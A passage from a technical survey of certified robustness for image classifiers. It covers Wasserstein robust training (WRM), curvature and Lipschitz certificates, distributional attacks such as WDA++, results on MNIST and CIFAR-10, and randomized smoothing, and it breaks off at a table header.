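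These bounds are far apart on the invented ten-image test set from the first section, where the true worst-case error rate at ρ = 0.25 was 70%. The lower bound is about 61%, which is the clean error plus a contribution of min(1, ρ/d²) from each correctly classified image with flipping distance d. The upper bound is 100%, because it is computed as if every image were as fragile as the two that flip at 0.3. In general, the upper bound on the error rate is useless if any correctly classified image can change label within √ρ. It is better suited to losses that grow gradually.

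### From loss to labels

A short derivation connects φ to the label of a single image. It uses only the definitions of φ and cross-entropy and is not a theorem from the WRM paper.

1. Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives the true label.
2. If the network predicts a different label, that label has a probability of at least p. The two probabilities sum to at most 1, so p ≤ 1/2 and the loss is at least log 2, or about 0.693.
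3. By the definition of φ, the loss at any x satisfies ℓ(x) ≤ φ + γ‖x − x₀‖₂².
4. If φ + γr² < log 2, the loss stays below log 2 throughout the ball of radius r, so the label is correct everywhere in it.

An image with φ < log 2 is therefore safe at every distance below √((log 2 − φ)/γ). With φ = 0.1 and γ = 1, this radius is √0.593 ≈ 0.77. The share of test images with φ + γr² < log 2 is a certified accuracy at radius r, the measure that papers on randomized smoothing report.

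The derivation is conservative. In a ten-class problem, a network can give the correct label a probability of 0.2 and still predict it if no other label reaches 0.2, but the log 2 rule does not certify such a point. Since φ cannot be negative, the penalty also limits the radius for any image to √(log 2/γ), which is 0.83 for γ = 1 and about 1.37 for γ = 0.37, the value used in the MNIST experiment. A user can try several penalties for each image and keep the largest radius.

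The bound on the average loss also limits the error rate. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with a mean of at most 0.2 reaches log 2 (about 0.693) in at most 0.2/0.693, or about 29%, of cases. A certificate of 0.2 therefore guarantees at least 71% accuracy under every distribution within the budget, while a certificate of log 2 or more guarantees nothing about accuracy.

Suppose every image in a test set has φ = 0.1 at γ = 1, and take ρ = 0.25. If an attacker can move each image by at most 0.5, the log 2 rule proves that no label changes, because every radius is 0.77. If only the average squared distance is limited to 0.25, the certificate is 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35, and Markov's inequality bounds the error rate at 50%. Each mistake requires a squared distance of at least 0.593, so the individual radii give a tighter bound of 0.25/0.593, or 42%. The same φ values thus certify 100%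 accuracy under the per-image limit and 58% under the average limit. Averaging the φ values discards information that is useful for certifying single images.

### Why an approximate maximum is not enough

Gradient ascent returns a value of the penalised loss that some image attains, so it can underestimate φ but never overestimate it. An underestimate makes the radius too large. In the previous section's ReLU example, which started at −0.1 with γ = 1, ascent returned 0 while the true φ was 0.15. If a loss of log 2 marks a mistake, the value 0 gives a radius of 0.83, although a mistake occurs at a distance of 0.79. The true φ gives a valid radius of 0.74.

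With a bound L on the curvature of the loss, an unfinished search can still give a rigorous upper bound on φ. When γ > L/2, which is the previous section's condition for a single peak, the maximum of the penalised loss exceeds its value at any point by at most ‖g‖²/(2(2γ − L)), where g is the gradient of the penalised loss at that point. Adding this margin to the value the search reached gives the upper bound.

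The value of L has to hold at every point where the maximum could lie. Sinha and colleagues propose checking concavity approximately by computing the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, at each training image. A Hessian describes the curvature at one point, and the loss may curve differently a short distance away. On MNIST, 98% of the training images passed this check, so about 1,200 of the 60,000 failed. A certificate for a new image needs a bound proved for the whole input space, or at least for a region around that image.

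The certified radius also depends on the size of the curvature bound L. If the clean loss is 0.05, its gradient has length 0.5 and its curvature is at most L, then the loss at distance r is at most 0.05 + 0.5r + Lr²/2. The image is safe as long as this stays below log 2. The radius is 0.74 for L = 1, 0.11 for L = 100 and 0.011 for L = 10,000. For large L, it shrinks roughly as 1/√L, so a bound 100 times too high makes the radius about ten times too small.

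### Curvature bounds that hold everywhere

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derive such bounds for networks with smooth activations. Their margin f(x) is the network's score for the true class minus its score for one other class. The label can change to that class only where f(x) reaches zero, so the certificate is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest point where f(x) = 0.

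To find it, they minimise ½‖x − x₀‖₂² + ηf(x) over x for a fixed multiplier η. This expression equals ½‖x − x₀‖₂² wherever f(x) = 0, so its minimum is a lower bound on half the squared distance to the boundary. They then choose the η that gives the highest bound. For positive η, dividing by η and reversing the sign gives the equivalent problem of maximising −f(x) − γ‖x − x₀‖₂², with γ = 1/(2η). This is WRM's inner problem with the negative margin in place of the loss, and it is easy to solve under the same condition, that γ is at least half the curvature bound.

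The bound depends only on the weights. For a two-layer network with sigmoid units, a simple version is 0.096 times the squared operator norm of the first weight matrix times the largest difference between the two classes' output weights. The constant 0.096 is the maximum second derivative of the sigmoid. For deeper networks, the formula adds one term per hidden layer, each a product of the norms of several weight matrices. These products can grow quickly with depth, so Singla and Feizi add the bound to the training loss as a penalty.

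The MNIST experiments compare the curvature bound proved for all inputs with the largest curvature measured at test images, averaged over pairs of classes. All the networks below use sigmoid units and were trained on worst-case perturbations found by the same optimisation method.

| Layers | Weight of curvature penalty | Measured curvature | Proved bound | Accuracy under PGD at 0.5 | Certified accuracy at 0.5 |
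|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 7.2 | 72 | 96.2% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| 3 | 0 | 19 | 3,295 | 90.3% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 8.7 | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| 4 | 0 | 87 | 343,582 | 83.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.7 | 10.2 | 94.7% | 93.4% |

Without the penalty, the proved curvature bound for the four-layer network is almost 4,000 times the measured curvature. The true maximum lies between the two, so the measurement cannot replace the proved bound, which is too loose to certify anything at this radius. A small penalty brings the two values close together and lowers clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point for each of these networks.

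Adversarial training alone does not have this effect. A three-layer network that Singla and Feizi trained with PGD kept 96.1% accuracy under attack at radius 0.5 but had a certified accuracy of 0%. They did not test WRM, but it also trains on perturbed images without directly penalising a curvature bound, so there is no reason to expect a deep WRM network to do much better under this method.

At the larger radius of 1.58, the best certified accuracies were 69.8%, 57.8% and 53.2% for networks with two, three and four layers. Two earlier methods that carry bounds through the network layer by layer, COAP and CROWN-IBP, reached at most 45.0%. The deeper networks needed a stronger penalty at this radius. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the four-layer network's certified accuracy was only 6.3%.

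By default, the certificate behind these figures considers only the class with the second-highest score. A complete certificate for the label needs the smallest radius over all nine other classes, which may be lower. The networks are also fully connected, an architecture that performs poorly on colour images. On CIFAR-10, with the curvature penalty but no adversarial training, the two-layer network had a clean accuracy of 45.4% and a certified accuracy of 26.5% at radius 0.5. Certified accuracy at the same radius was 18.3% with three layers and 21.1% with four.

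Singla and Feizi also tested randomized smoothing on the same two MNIST classes, with networks of the same sizes. At radius 0.5, smoothing with σ = 0.25 certified 93.8%, 94.0% and 93.7% for two, three and four sigmoid layers, compared with 95.6%, 95.0% and 93.4% for their own method. They caution against a direct comparison because smoothing's certificate holds only with high probability. They also prove that averaging a binary classifier's decisions over Gaussian noise limits the curvature of the averaged function to 1/σ² (4 for σ = 0.5), whatever the network's depth. The noise therefore gives smoothing a global curvature bound, which WRM has to derive from the network's weights.

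In principle, their result could complete WRM's certificate. The Hessian of cross-entropy combines the curvature of the margins with the squared slope of the scores. If K bounds the curvature of every margin and B is a Lipschitz constant for the vector of scores, then L ≤ K + B²/2. This bound follows from the formula for the Hessian and does not appear in either paper. Any γ above half this bound makes φ provably computable, and the log 2 rule then gives a deterministic radius for each image. The radius is useful only if training keeps both K and B small.

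### Lipschitz bounds and attacks with an average budget

Another bound on WRM's worst-case loss avoids the inner search. If the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance, then φ is at most the clean loss plus K²/(4γ), as the previous section noted. Choosing γ = K/(2√ρ) makes the certificate equal to the mean clean loss plus K√ρ. Finding a K that is both valid and small is difficult.

Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) study how small K can be in *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks*. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is linear within each one, with its slope given by a matrix called the Jacobian. For ℓ2 distance and cross-entropy, they prove that √2 times the largest Jacobian norm over all regions is a valid K. Their budget limits the average distance to ε, while WRM's limits the average squared distance to ρ.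 Every distribution within WRM's budget at ρ = ε² is also within theirs, so the upper bound applies to WRM too.

They also prove a lower bound of mean loss plus kε, where k is the fastest rate at which a wrong class's score can rise relative to the true class's along a direction that never leaves its linear region. The two bounds coincide if the steepest direction in the steepest region never leaves that region. Otherwise, the Lipschitz bound can be too high. In their example, the loss has slope 1 between −1 and 1 and slope ½ further out, and the only data point is at 2. The Lipschitz constant is 1, but the worst-case loss rises by only ε/2, because moving toward the steep part reduces the loss.

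This tightness has little to do with real images. The proof of the lower bound moves a tiny share of one example's weight arbitrarily far along a straight line, well outside the range of valid pixel values. The demonstration that the bounds can meet uses a network with two inputs and eight hidden units, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that computing the lower bound by searching every region is impractical. They state a similar pair of bounds for all smooth networks, but the lower bound does not hold for all of them. If the last hidden layer has sigmoid units, the scores are bounded and so is the loss, whereas the lower bound, the mean loss plus kε, grows without limit as ε increases, a problem that does not affect the upper bound.

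Their experiments on full-size networks evaluate attacks rather than certificates. An attack called WDA++ estimates how far each image must move before its label changes. It takes gradient steps until the label flips, then refines the distance with a binary search. It sorts the images by this distance and applies the budget to those with the shortest distances first, the same method used in the first section to find the worst case for ten images. The estimated distances may be too long, so the resulting accuracy is an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy.

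Le and colleagues tested networks from RobustBench, a public collection of models trained for robustness. For CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 perturbations, they used a budget of 0.5. The table compares WDA++ with AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks that keeps every image within the radius. The middle column of attack results uses exactly WRM's budget at ρ = 0.25.

| Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, each image within 0.5 | WDA++, average squared distance 0.25 | WDA++, average distance 0.5 |
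|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| WideResNet-28-10, first version | 95.2% | 83.7% | 68.1% | 57.4% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 90.9% | 77.2% | 53.1% | 39.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 89.8% | 74.4% | 58.6% | 48.4% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 88.0% | 66.1% | 42.9% | 31.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10, second version | 89.1% | 66.4% | 39.9% | 27.8% |

Moving from a per-image limit to WRM's average budget lowers accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points. This drop comes from choosing which images to attack. A simpler version of the attack, which moves half of every image's weight up to 0.71 away and leaves the other half in place, was weaker than AutoAttack on all six networks. W-PGD, an earlier attack with an average budget, rescales all perturbations together, so it uses part of the budget on images that are hard to flip. WDA++ reached a lower accuracy than W-PGD on every network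 in the table.

The ranking of networks also changes. WideResNet-34-10 beats ResNet-18 by 2.8 points under AutoAttack but trails it by 5.5 points under WRM's budget. The order also reverses between the first two networks and between the last two, though by smaller margins. These reversals are based on estimated distances, but they suggest that robustness under an average budget is a poor guide to which of two similar networks better resists small changes to each image.

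The same pattern appears on larger datasets, where the experiments used ℓ∞ perturbations. For a Swin-L transformer on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, accuracy was 59.7% under AutoAttack and 31.0% under WDA++ with p = 2. Le and colleagues conclude that standard benchmarks significantly overestimate robustness. This is true if the threat is a shift in the whole distribution with an average budget. But if an attacker can change each image by at most 0.5, changing one image less does not allow a larger change to another, and AutoAttack measures the right quantity.

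These attacks also limit what any certificate of WRM's kind could prove. For WideResNet-70-16, WDA++ found a distribution within ρ = 0.25 on which the network is wrong 33% of the time. Any valid bound on the error rate at that budget must therefore be at least 33%, and because each mistake has a loss of at least log 2, any valid bound on mean cross-entropy must be at least 0.23. AutoAttack, the strongest standard per-image attack, produced errors on only 15% of images when each was held within 0.5. Even a perfectly tight certificate for the average budget would fall 18 points short of the network's accuracy under AutoAttack. A radius calculated for each image from its own φ avoids this gap, but it depends on a curvature bound that nobody in these studies has computed for a network of this size.

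## WRM on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Researchers have tested WRM mainly by attacking networks trained with it. Sinha and colleagues ran these tests on MNIST in the original paper, Farnia and colleagues extended them to CIFAR-10, and later work applied other forms of Wasserstein training to much larger networks. WRM's advantage over ordinary adversarial training depends on the size of the attack, and one recent experiment found no advantage even over ERM.

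### The original MNIST experiment

Sinha and colleagues trained the same small network in five ways. It has three convolutional layers with ELU activations and filters of 8×8, 6×6 and 5×5 pixels, followed by a fully connected layer. They trained it once with ERM, once with WRM at γ of about 0.37, and three times with adversarial training that limits the perturbation's ℓ2 norm to ε. The three adversarial methods were the fast gradient method (FGM), an iterated version of it (IFGM), and PGD. FGM takes a single step of length ε along the loss gradient.

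Because ε² equals the average squared distance of WRM's perturbations, the training budgets match only on average. During training, WRM can move a vulnerable image further than ε and the other methods cannot, which may explain some of WRM's advantage.

All five networks classified at least 99% of clean test images correctly, so robust training barely reduced clean accuracy at this budget. Sinha and colleagues then ran 15-step PGD attacks of increasing size, in both the ℓ2 and the ℓ∞ norm. Every adversarially trained network had a lower error than the ERM network, and WRM had the lowest error, even compared with the network trained on PGD. Attacks with FGM and IFGM showed the same trends. The results are reported as curves of error against attack size, which makes them hard to compare with the tables in later papers.

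Concavity held at 98% of the training images, so this experiment is close to the conditions that WRM's theory assumes. The plotted certificate on the mean loss stayed above the estimated worst-case test loss.

A further test measured how steep the loss is around test images by letting an adversary perturb each image under a fixed penalty and recording the average squared distance the images moved. This distance differed by orders of magnitude across the five networks and was smallest for the WRM network at almost every penalty. An image moves in proportion to the loss gradient at its destination, so a hundredfold difference in squared distance corresponds to roughly a tenfold difference in gradient. A very confident network can also have small gradients because its loss is close to zero, so this measure alone is weak evidence of robustness. The PGD curves are better evidence because PGD normalises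 the gradient, so its steps do not shrink when the gradient does.

Sinha and colleagues also lowered the penalty until each network misclassified the same handwritten 8. IFGM's network then predicted 2, PGD's predicted 0, and the other three predicted 3. They judged that the altered digits that fooled the WRM network looked like the digits it predicted, and that this was less consistently true for the other networks. If they are right, an attacker has to change what the image shows to fool WRM, but they based this judgement on looking at a handful of digits.

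### Larger budgets

WRM's advantage shrinks as the budget grows. When Sinha and colleagues halved γ, which broke concavity for more than 10% of the images, the methods' error curves moved closer together. They also trained networks with a range of penalties and attacked all of them with the same penalised adversary. Lowering the training penalty brought diminishing gains in robustness, which they attribute to the inner search becoming unreliable.

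The WRM paper also compared WRM with networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, the more common choice at the time. The ℓ∞ limit for this training was the average ℓ∞ size of WRM's perturbations. When the perturbations allowed in training were small, WRM matched the other methods. When they were large, WRM had lower error on clean images and under small ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, but higher error under large attacks, especially ℓ∞ attacks.

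The matching rule helps explain this pattern. An ℓ2 adversary tends to concentrate its changes on a few influential pixels. If it changes 25 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.2 each, the perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of 1 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.2. But a network trained with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.2 is trained against changes of up to 0.2 to all 784 pixels at once, which can have an ℓ2 norm as large as 5.6. ℓ∞ training therefore used perturbations much larger in ℓ2 norm than WRM did, so it is unsurprising that its networks did better under large attacks and worse on clean images.

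Sinha and colleagues conclude that WRM is a practical alternative at moderate levels of robustness. They add that large ℓ∞ attacks can make an image unrecognisable to people, so robustness to them may be the wrong goal. This is reasonable for ℓ∞ attacks, but it does not address large ℓ2 budgets, where WRM's lead also shrank.

*Gradient Flow Sampler-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reports an MNIST experiment that is even less favourable to WRM. It compares several methods on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, under PGD attacks of three strengths.

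| Training | Error, no attack | Weakest ℓ2 attack | Middle ℓ2 attack | Strongest ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.92% | 3.05% | 10.80% | 27.44% |
| WRM | 0.98% | 3.47% | 11.66% | 29.22% |

WRM's average error was slightly higher than ERM's in every column, but by about one standard deviation or less. Under ℓ∞ attacks of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, WRM's errors were 3.6%, 11.5% and 29.2%. The paper attributes WRM's poor results to the non-convex loss. Its own methods, which add entropy regularisation to the adversary, did better.

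This result conflicts with the original finding that WRM clearly beats ERM. The two experiments used different networks, and the choice of γ could matter even more, because WRM approaches ERM as γ grows. The new result shows that WRM does not reliably add robustness on MNIST without careful tuning, but the original curves could still be correct.

### Training accuracy and test accuracy

Farnia and colleagues studied whether robustness learned on training images carries over to test images. They trained networks with ERM, FGM, PGD and WRM on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of colour photographs of house numbers. For CIFAR-10 they used versions of the convolutional networks AlexNet, Inception and ResNet, as well as fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers of 512 ELU units. For MNIST they used the same fully connected networks and the convolutional network of Sinha and colleagues.

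Farnia and colleagues trained each network with and without spectral normalization. The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its linear map can stretch a vector. Spectral normalization caps this factor at a chosen value β by replacing the layer's weights W with W/max(1, σ(W)/β), where σ(W) is the current spectral norm. They chose β for each network from four to six candidates, using 500 validation images. For convolutional layers, they computed the norm of the whole convolution rather than of the filter alone, because the filter passes over the same pixel repeatedly and can amplify a change to it several times.

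The table gives accuracy for the WRM-trained networks after WRM's own penalised attack.

| Dataset | Network | Training images | Test images | Training images, normalized | Test images, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 100% | 61% | 76% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet with ELU | 100% | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | Inception | 100% | 66% | 100% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 100% | 63% | 100% | 66% |
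| CIFAR-10 | 1 hidden layer | 60% | 41% | 62% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 hidden layers | 87% | 35% | 73% | 52% |
| MNIST | Convolutional, ELU | 95% | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| MNIST | 1 hidden layer | 92% | 88% | 92% | 88% |
| MNIST | 2 hidden layers | 97% | 88% | 98% | 90% |
| SVHN | AlexNet | 100% | 83% | 87% | 84% |

Without normalization, the four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 resisted the attack on nearly every training image but failed on 34% to 40% of test images. This gap between training and test images is much wider than for ERM on clean images, where AlexNet scored 100% in training and 79% on the test set. On MNIST the gap for WRM was only 3 to 9 points, so the problem was hard to see in the original experiment.

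AlexNet's accuracy under PGD was 99% on training images and 50% on test images, an even wider gap. WRM's test accuracy was higher, at 61%, but this does not show that WRM is more robust, because the attacks differ. The PGD attack could move every image by 2.44, while WRM's attack had a penalty and no fixed radius. The value 2.44 is 0.05 times the average image norm, so that norm must be about 49. A completely white CIFAR-10 image has a norm of only 55 when pixels are scaled from 0 to 1, so the images were almost certainly on a different scale, and 2.44 is not comparable with radii such as 0.5.

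Spectral normalization raised WRM's test accuracy for eight of the ten networks and left it unchanged for the other two. The fully connected networks gained the most. The four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 gained an average of 2 points, compared with about 8 for PGD. AlexNet's gap between training and test accuracy narrowed from 39 points to 11, mostly because training accuracy fell by 24 points.

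Another experiment used CIFAR-10 training images with random labels. AlexNet still learned the labels when trained with FGM, PGD or WRM, only slightly more slowly than with ERM. Training on worst-case perturbations therefore does not stop a network from memorising its data. With enough spectral normalization, the network had difficulty fitting random labels but did as well or better on test images with true labels.

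The plots of WRM's certificate leave out the sampling error term, and these results show why that matters. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet misclassifies 39% of test images under attack, so its average loss on perturbed test images is at least 0.39 × log 2, or 0.27, even though it correctly classifies essentially all the perturbed training images.

Sinha and colleagues' theorem on how adversarial perturbations generalise concerns distance. When γ is large enough to make the adversary's objective concave, the average squared distance that the adversary moves training images approaches its population value at a rate of about √(d/n), for d weights and n images. A network can satisfy this and still misclassify a much larger share of perturbed test images than of perturbed training images.

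Farnia and colleagues prove a bound on the error rate itself. They write WRM's penalty as (λ/2)‖δ‖₂², so that λ is twice the γ used so far. With high probability, the error rate under WRM's attack on new data is at most the share of training images that the network classifies wrongly or with a margin of at most m under attack, plus a term that shrinks as 1/(m√n). This second term grows with the layers' spectral norms and becomes infinite as λ falls towards

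K = (∏ᵢ‖Wᵢ‖₂) · Σᵢ ∏_{j≤i}‖Wⱼ‖₂,

which is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the loss gradient. Reducing the spectral norms lowers K and tightens the bound, which is their argument for normalization.

The theorem requires λ to exceed K, and the CIFAR-10 experiments appear to fall far short of that. They use a λ of 0.002 times the average norm, or about 0.1, while a five-layer network in which every spectral norm equals 1 has K = 5. For AlexNet under PGD, the cap on spectral norms was 1.6 rather than 1. K may greatly overstate the true constant, so the inner problem could still be concave near many images. The theorem explains why normalization should help, but it doesn't guarantee anything about these networks.

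Smooth activations also made little difference. AlexNet's test accuracy under WRM's attack was 61% with ReLU units and 60% with ELU units. The search for perturbations is less reliable with ReLU, so the 61% could be too high, but the comparison provides no evidence that ELU helps on CIFAR-10.

Training AlexNet for 40 epochs (passes through the training data) took 229 seconds with ERM, 2,917 with PGD and 3,076 with WRM. WRM took about 13 times as long as ERM, somewhat more than the factor of 5 to 10 that Sinha and colleagues report, but only 5% longer than PGD.

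### Wasserstein training of larger networks

Bai, He, Jiang and Obłój have written two papers on networks far larger than those in the WRM experiments. In the first, *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, they attacked existing RobustBench models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They also proposed two training methods but did not test them.

The paper's attack, W-PGD, moves images further when their losses are steeper. It works less well with cross-entropy, which keeps rising after an image is misclassified, so the attack uses up some of its perturbation budget on images that are already wrong. The paper replaces cross-entropy with a loss based on the true class's lead over the runner-up, fixed at zero once the image is misclassified. For leading CIFAR-10 models at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, average accuracy was 75.8% under AutoAttack, 74.6% under W-PGD with cross-entropy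 and 61.7% under W-PGD with the new loss.

They observe that earlier papers motivated training with distributional threats but tested the networks with ordinary per-image attacks. This is largely true of the original MNIST experiment, although Sinha and colleagues also measured test error under a penalised adversary. Per-image PGD curves show that WRM can help against a standard attacker, but they don't measure how well it withstands an adversary with the average budget it was designed for.

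The second paper, *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks*, does train networks, using a method based on TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty to the clean loss for giving different outputs on clean and perturbed images. Bai and colleagues generated the perturbed images with W-PGD instead of a per-image attack. They capped the root-mean-square ℓ∞ distance at 8/255 and gave batches with steeper losses a larger share of this budget. Unlike WRM, this method lets the user set the budget directly, but it does not make the inner search concave.

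Five CIFAR-10 WideResNets from RobustBench were fine-tuned for up to 20 epochs on 40,000 of the original training images, with the other 10,000 kept for validation. The table shows each network's accuracy before and after fine-tuning with the best settings tried for that network.

| Network | Clean | Attack with each image within 8/255 | Attack with an average budget of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang et al. (2019) | 84.9% → 83.7% | 57.1% → 60.0% | 43.0% → 50.5% |
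| Chen and Lee (2024) | 86.5% → 85.4% | 60.1% → 62.1% | 43.8% → 53.4% |
| Gowal et al. (2020) | 89.5% → 85.9% | 66.4% → 63.4% | 51.0% → 52.1% |
| Cui et al. (2023) | 92.2% → 88.9% | 70.9% → 68.7% | 53.2% → 58.0% |
| Wang et al. (2023) | 92.4% → 91.5% | 70.6% → 69.2% | 52.1% → 55.9% |

Accuracy under the average budget rose by 1 to 10 points, while clean accuracy fell by 1 to 4 points. Per-image robustness improved only for the first two networks, whose original training used no extra data. The other three were originally trained with additional or synthetic images, and fine-tuning them on the original dataset alone lowered their accuracy under the per-image attack. Bai and colleagues suggest that training from scratch on both kinds of attack might avoid this loss, but they left that for later because of the computation required.

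These gains are all in accuracy under attack, measured with the same 20-step W-PGD used in training. Le and colleagues tested W-PGD and one of their own attacks on three CIFAR-100 WideResNets with the same ℓ∞ budget. Accuracy was 25%, 29% and 25% under W-PGD, but 15%, 19% and 14% under their attack. W-PGD therefore overstated robustness by 10 to 11 points, slightly more than the largest gain from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning might still improve accuracy under a stronger attack, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

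Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues stay closer to WRM by keeping its penalised objective in their CIFAR-10 experiments. They tried exchanging perturbations within a batch, and also tried using a neural network to represent a single convex function whose gradient gives all the adversary's moves. The second method rules out badly matched destinations like those in their two-hill example. They were studying the inner search and did not try to build a state-of-the-art robust classifier.

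### Whether any of these results is certified

None of the papers by Sinha, Farnia, Bai and their colleagues reports per-image certified accuracy for WRM on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Sinha and colleagues certify a mean loss, and Farnia and colleagues bound an error rate under one attack.

The first paper by Bai and colleagues does describe its bounds on accuracy as "asymptotically certified", which means something weaker than a proved radius. Let V(0) be the average clean loss, V(δ) the worst-case loss at budget δ, and W(0) the average clean loss on misclassified images. Their lower bound on the share of clean accuracy that survives an attack is

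(W(0) − V(δ)) / (W(0) − V(0)),

up to an error that becomes negligible relative to δ as δ shrinks. If a network has 90% clean accuracy and these losses are 0.3, 0.5 and 1.5, the formula gives 1.0/1.2, or 83%, which implies an accuracy of about 75% under attack.

The formula is very fast to compute when a first-order estimate replaces V(δ). For 100 images and one WideResNet, computing both the upper and lower bounds took about half a second, compared with 456 seconds for AutoAttack. But the theory does not establish how small δ must be for the estimate to hold. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the lower bound for some networks was higher than their accuracy under AutoAttack, so it was not a valid lower bound. The formula gives a quick estimate for small budgets, but it applies only to the test set as a whole and does not show that any particular image is safe.

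## Randomized smoothing and its certified radius

WRM can certify a single image's label only with a curvature bound that is hard to obtain for a large network. Randomized smoothing does not need this bound because it certifies a vote over the network's labels for many noisy copies of the image. Cohen and colleagues proved that this vote has a guaranteed ℓ2 radius for any network.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

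The base classifier f can be any function from images to labels. Smoothing adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and the smoothed classifier g returns the most likely label:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Suppose f gives noisy copies of x the label A with probability p_A and the runner-up label with probability p_B. The theorem states that g returns A at every point closer to x than

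R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. The formula still gives a valid radius when a lower bound replaces p_A and an upper bound replaces p_B.

In the worst case, the runner-up class has all the remaining probability, so p_B = 1 − p_A and the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If the runner-up instead has probability 0.05, the full formula gives 0.73.

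The simplified formula also shows how reliably f must label noisy copies to reach a given radius.

| Noise level σ | p_A needed for radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84.1% | 97.7% | 99.997% | practically 100% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 84.1% | 97.7% | 99.997% |
| 1.0 | 59.9% | 69.1% | 84.1% | 97.7% |

More noise lowers the required probability but makes the copies harder to classify, so raising σ allows larger radii but reduces accuracy. The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against: on a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.5, a typical noise vector has an ℓ2 norm of about 28, while the certified radii are below 2. Higher-resolution images can be classified under more noise because neighbouring pixels carry overlapping information about the same object. Cohen and colleagues point out that this allows a larger σ and therefore larger radii.

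### Why the radius holds, and why it cannot be larger

We fix a perturbation δ and, for simplicity, consider two classes. The noisy copies of x form a Gaussian cloud centred on x, and the noisy copies of x + δ form the same cloud shifted by δ. The proof assumes only that f labels at least a share p_A of the first cloud as A. The task is to find the smallest share of the second cloud that such an f could label as A.

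At a point z, the density of the second cloud divided by that of the first is exp(δᵀ(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²)). This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ and grows with that distance. The probability of label A under the first cloud is fixed, so the worst possible f assigns A where the ratio is lowest, which makes A as unlikely as possible under the second cloud. These points form a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. The argument is essentially the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which the best test for telling two distributions apart thresholds the ratio of their densities.

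For a half-space the calculation is one-dimensional. The boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Shifting the centre of the cloud towards it by ‖δ‖₂ leaves a share

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

with the label A. This is a majority exactly when ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the example with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, a perturbation of 0.5 can lower the share from 90% to 61% at worst, and one of 0.64 can lower it to 50%.

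The bound is tight because the half-space is a possible base classifier with the right value of p_A, and its smoothed label changes just beyond R, so nobody can prove a larger radius from the class probabilities alone. Earlier analyses of the same smoothed classifier by Lecuyer and colleagues, using differential privacy, and by Li and colleagues, using information theory, gave smaller radii. For a linear base classifier, R equals the distance to the decision boundary. A neural network's decision regions are not half-spaces, so its smoothed version may be robust well beyond R.

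Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) give a shorter proof in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* by showing that Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed probability of any class changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The user therefore sets the smoothness directly by choosing σ.

### Certifying an image by sampling

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure, CERTIFY, has four steps:

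1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many receive the candidate label.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound on p_A from this count, with a failure probability α of 0.1%.
4. If the bound exceeds 1/2, return the label and the radius σ times Φ⁻¹ of the bound. Otherwise, abstain.

Step 2 needs fresh noisy copies because a label may be the most common in one sample partly by luck, and reusing that sample would overstate the label's probability.

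If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies receive the candidate label, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius for σ = 0.5 is 0.63, close to the 0.64 for a known probability of 0.9. If 900 of 1,000 copies receive it, the bound is about 0.87 and the radius falls to about 0.55. At 100,000 samples, the procedure abstains when fewer than about 50.5% of the copies receive the candidate label.

CERTIFY also abstains on some images that the theorem could certify. If label A has a probability of 40% and no other label exceeds 5%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.35 at σ = 0.5. CERTIFY uses the remaining 60% as its upper bound on the runner-up's probability, so it abstains. This matters most for datasets with many classes.

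Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all n noisy copies of an image receive the same label, the lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n), so the radius cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

| Noisy copies n | Largest radius with α = 0.1% | For σ = 0.25 | For σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
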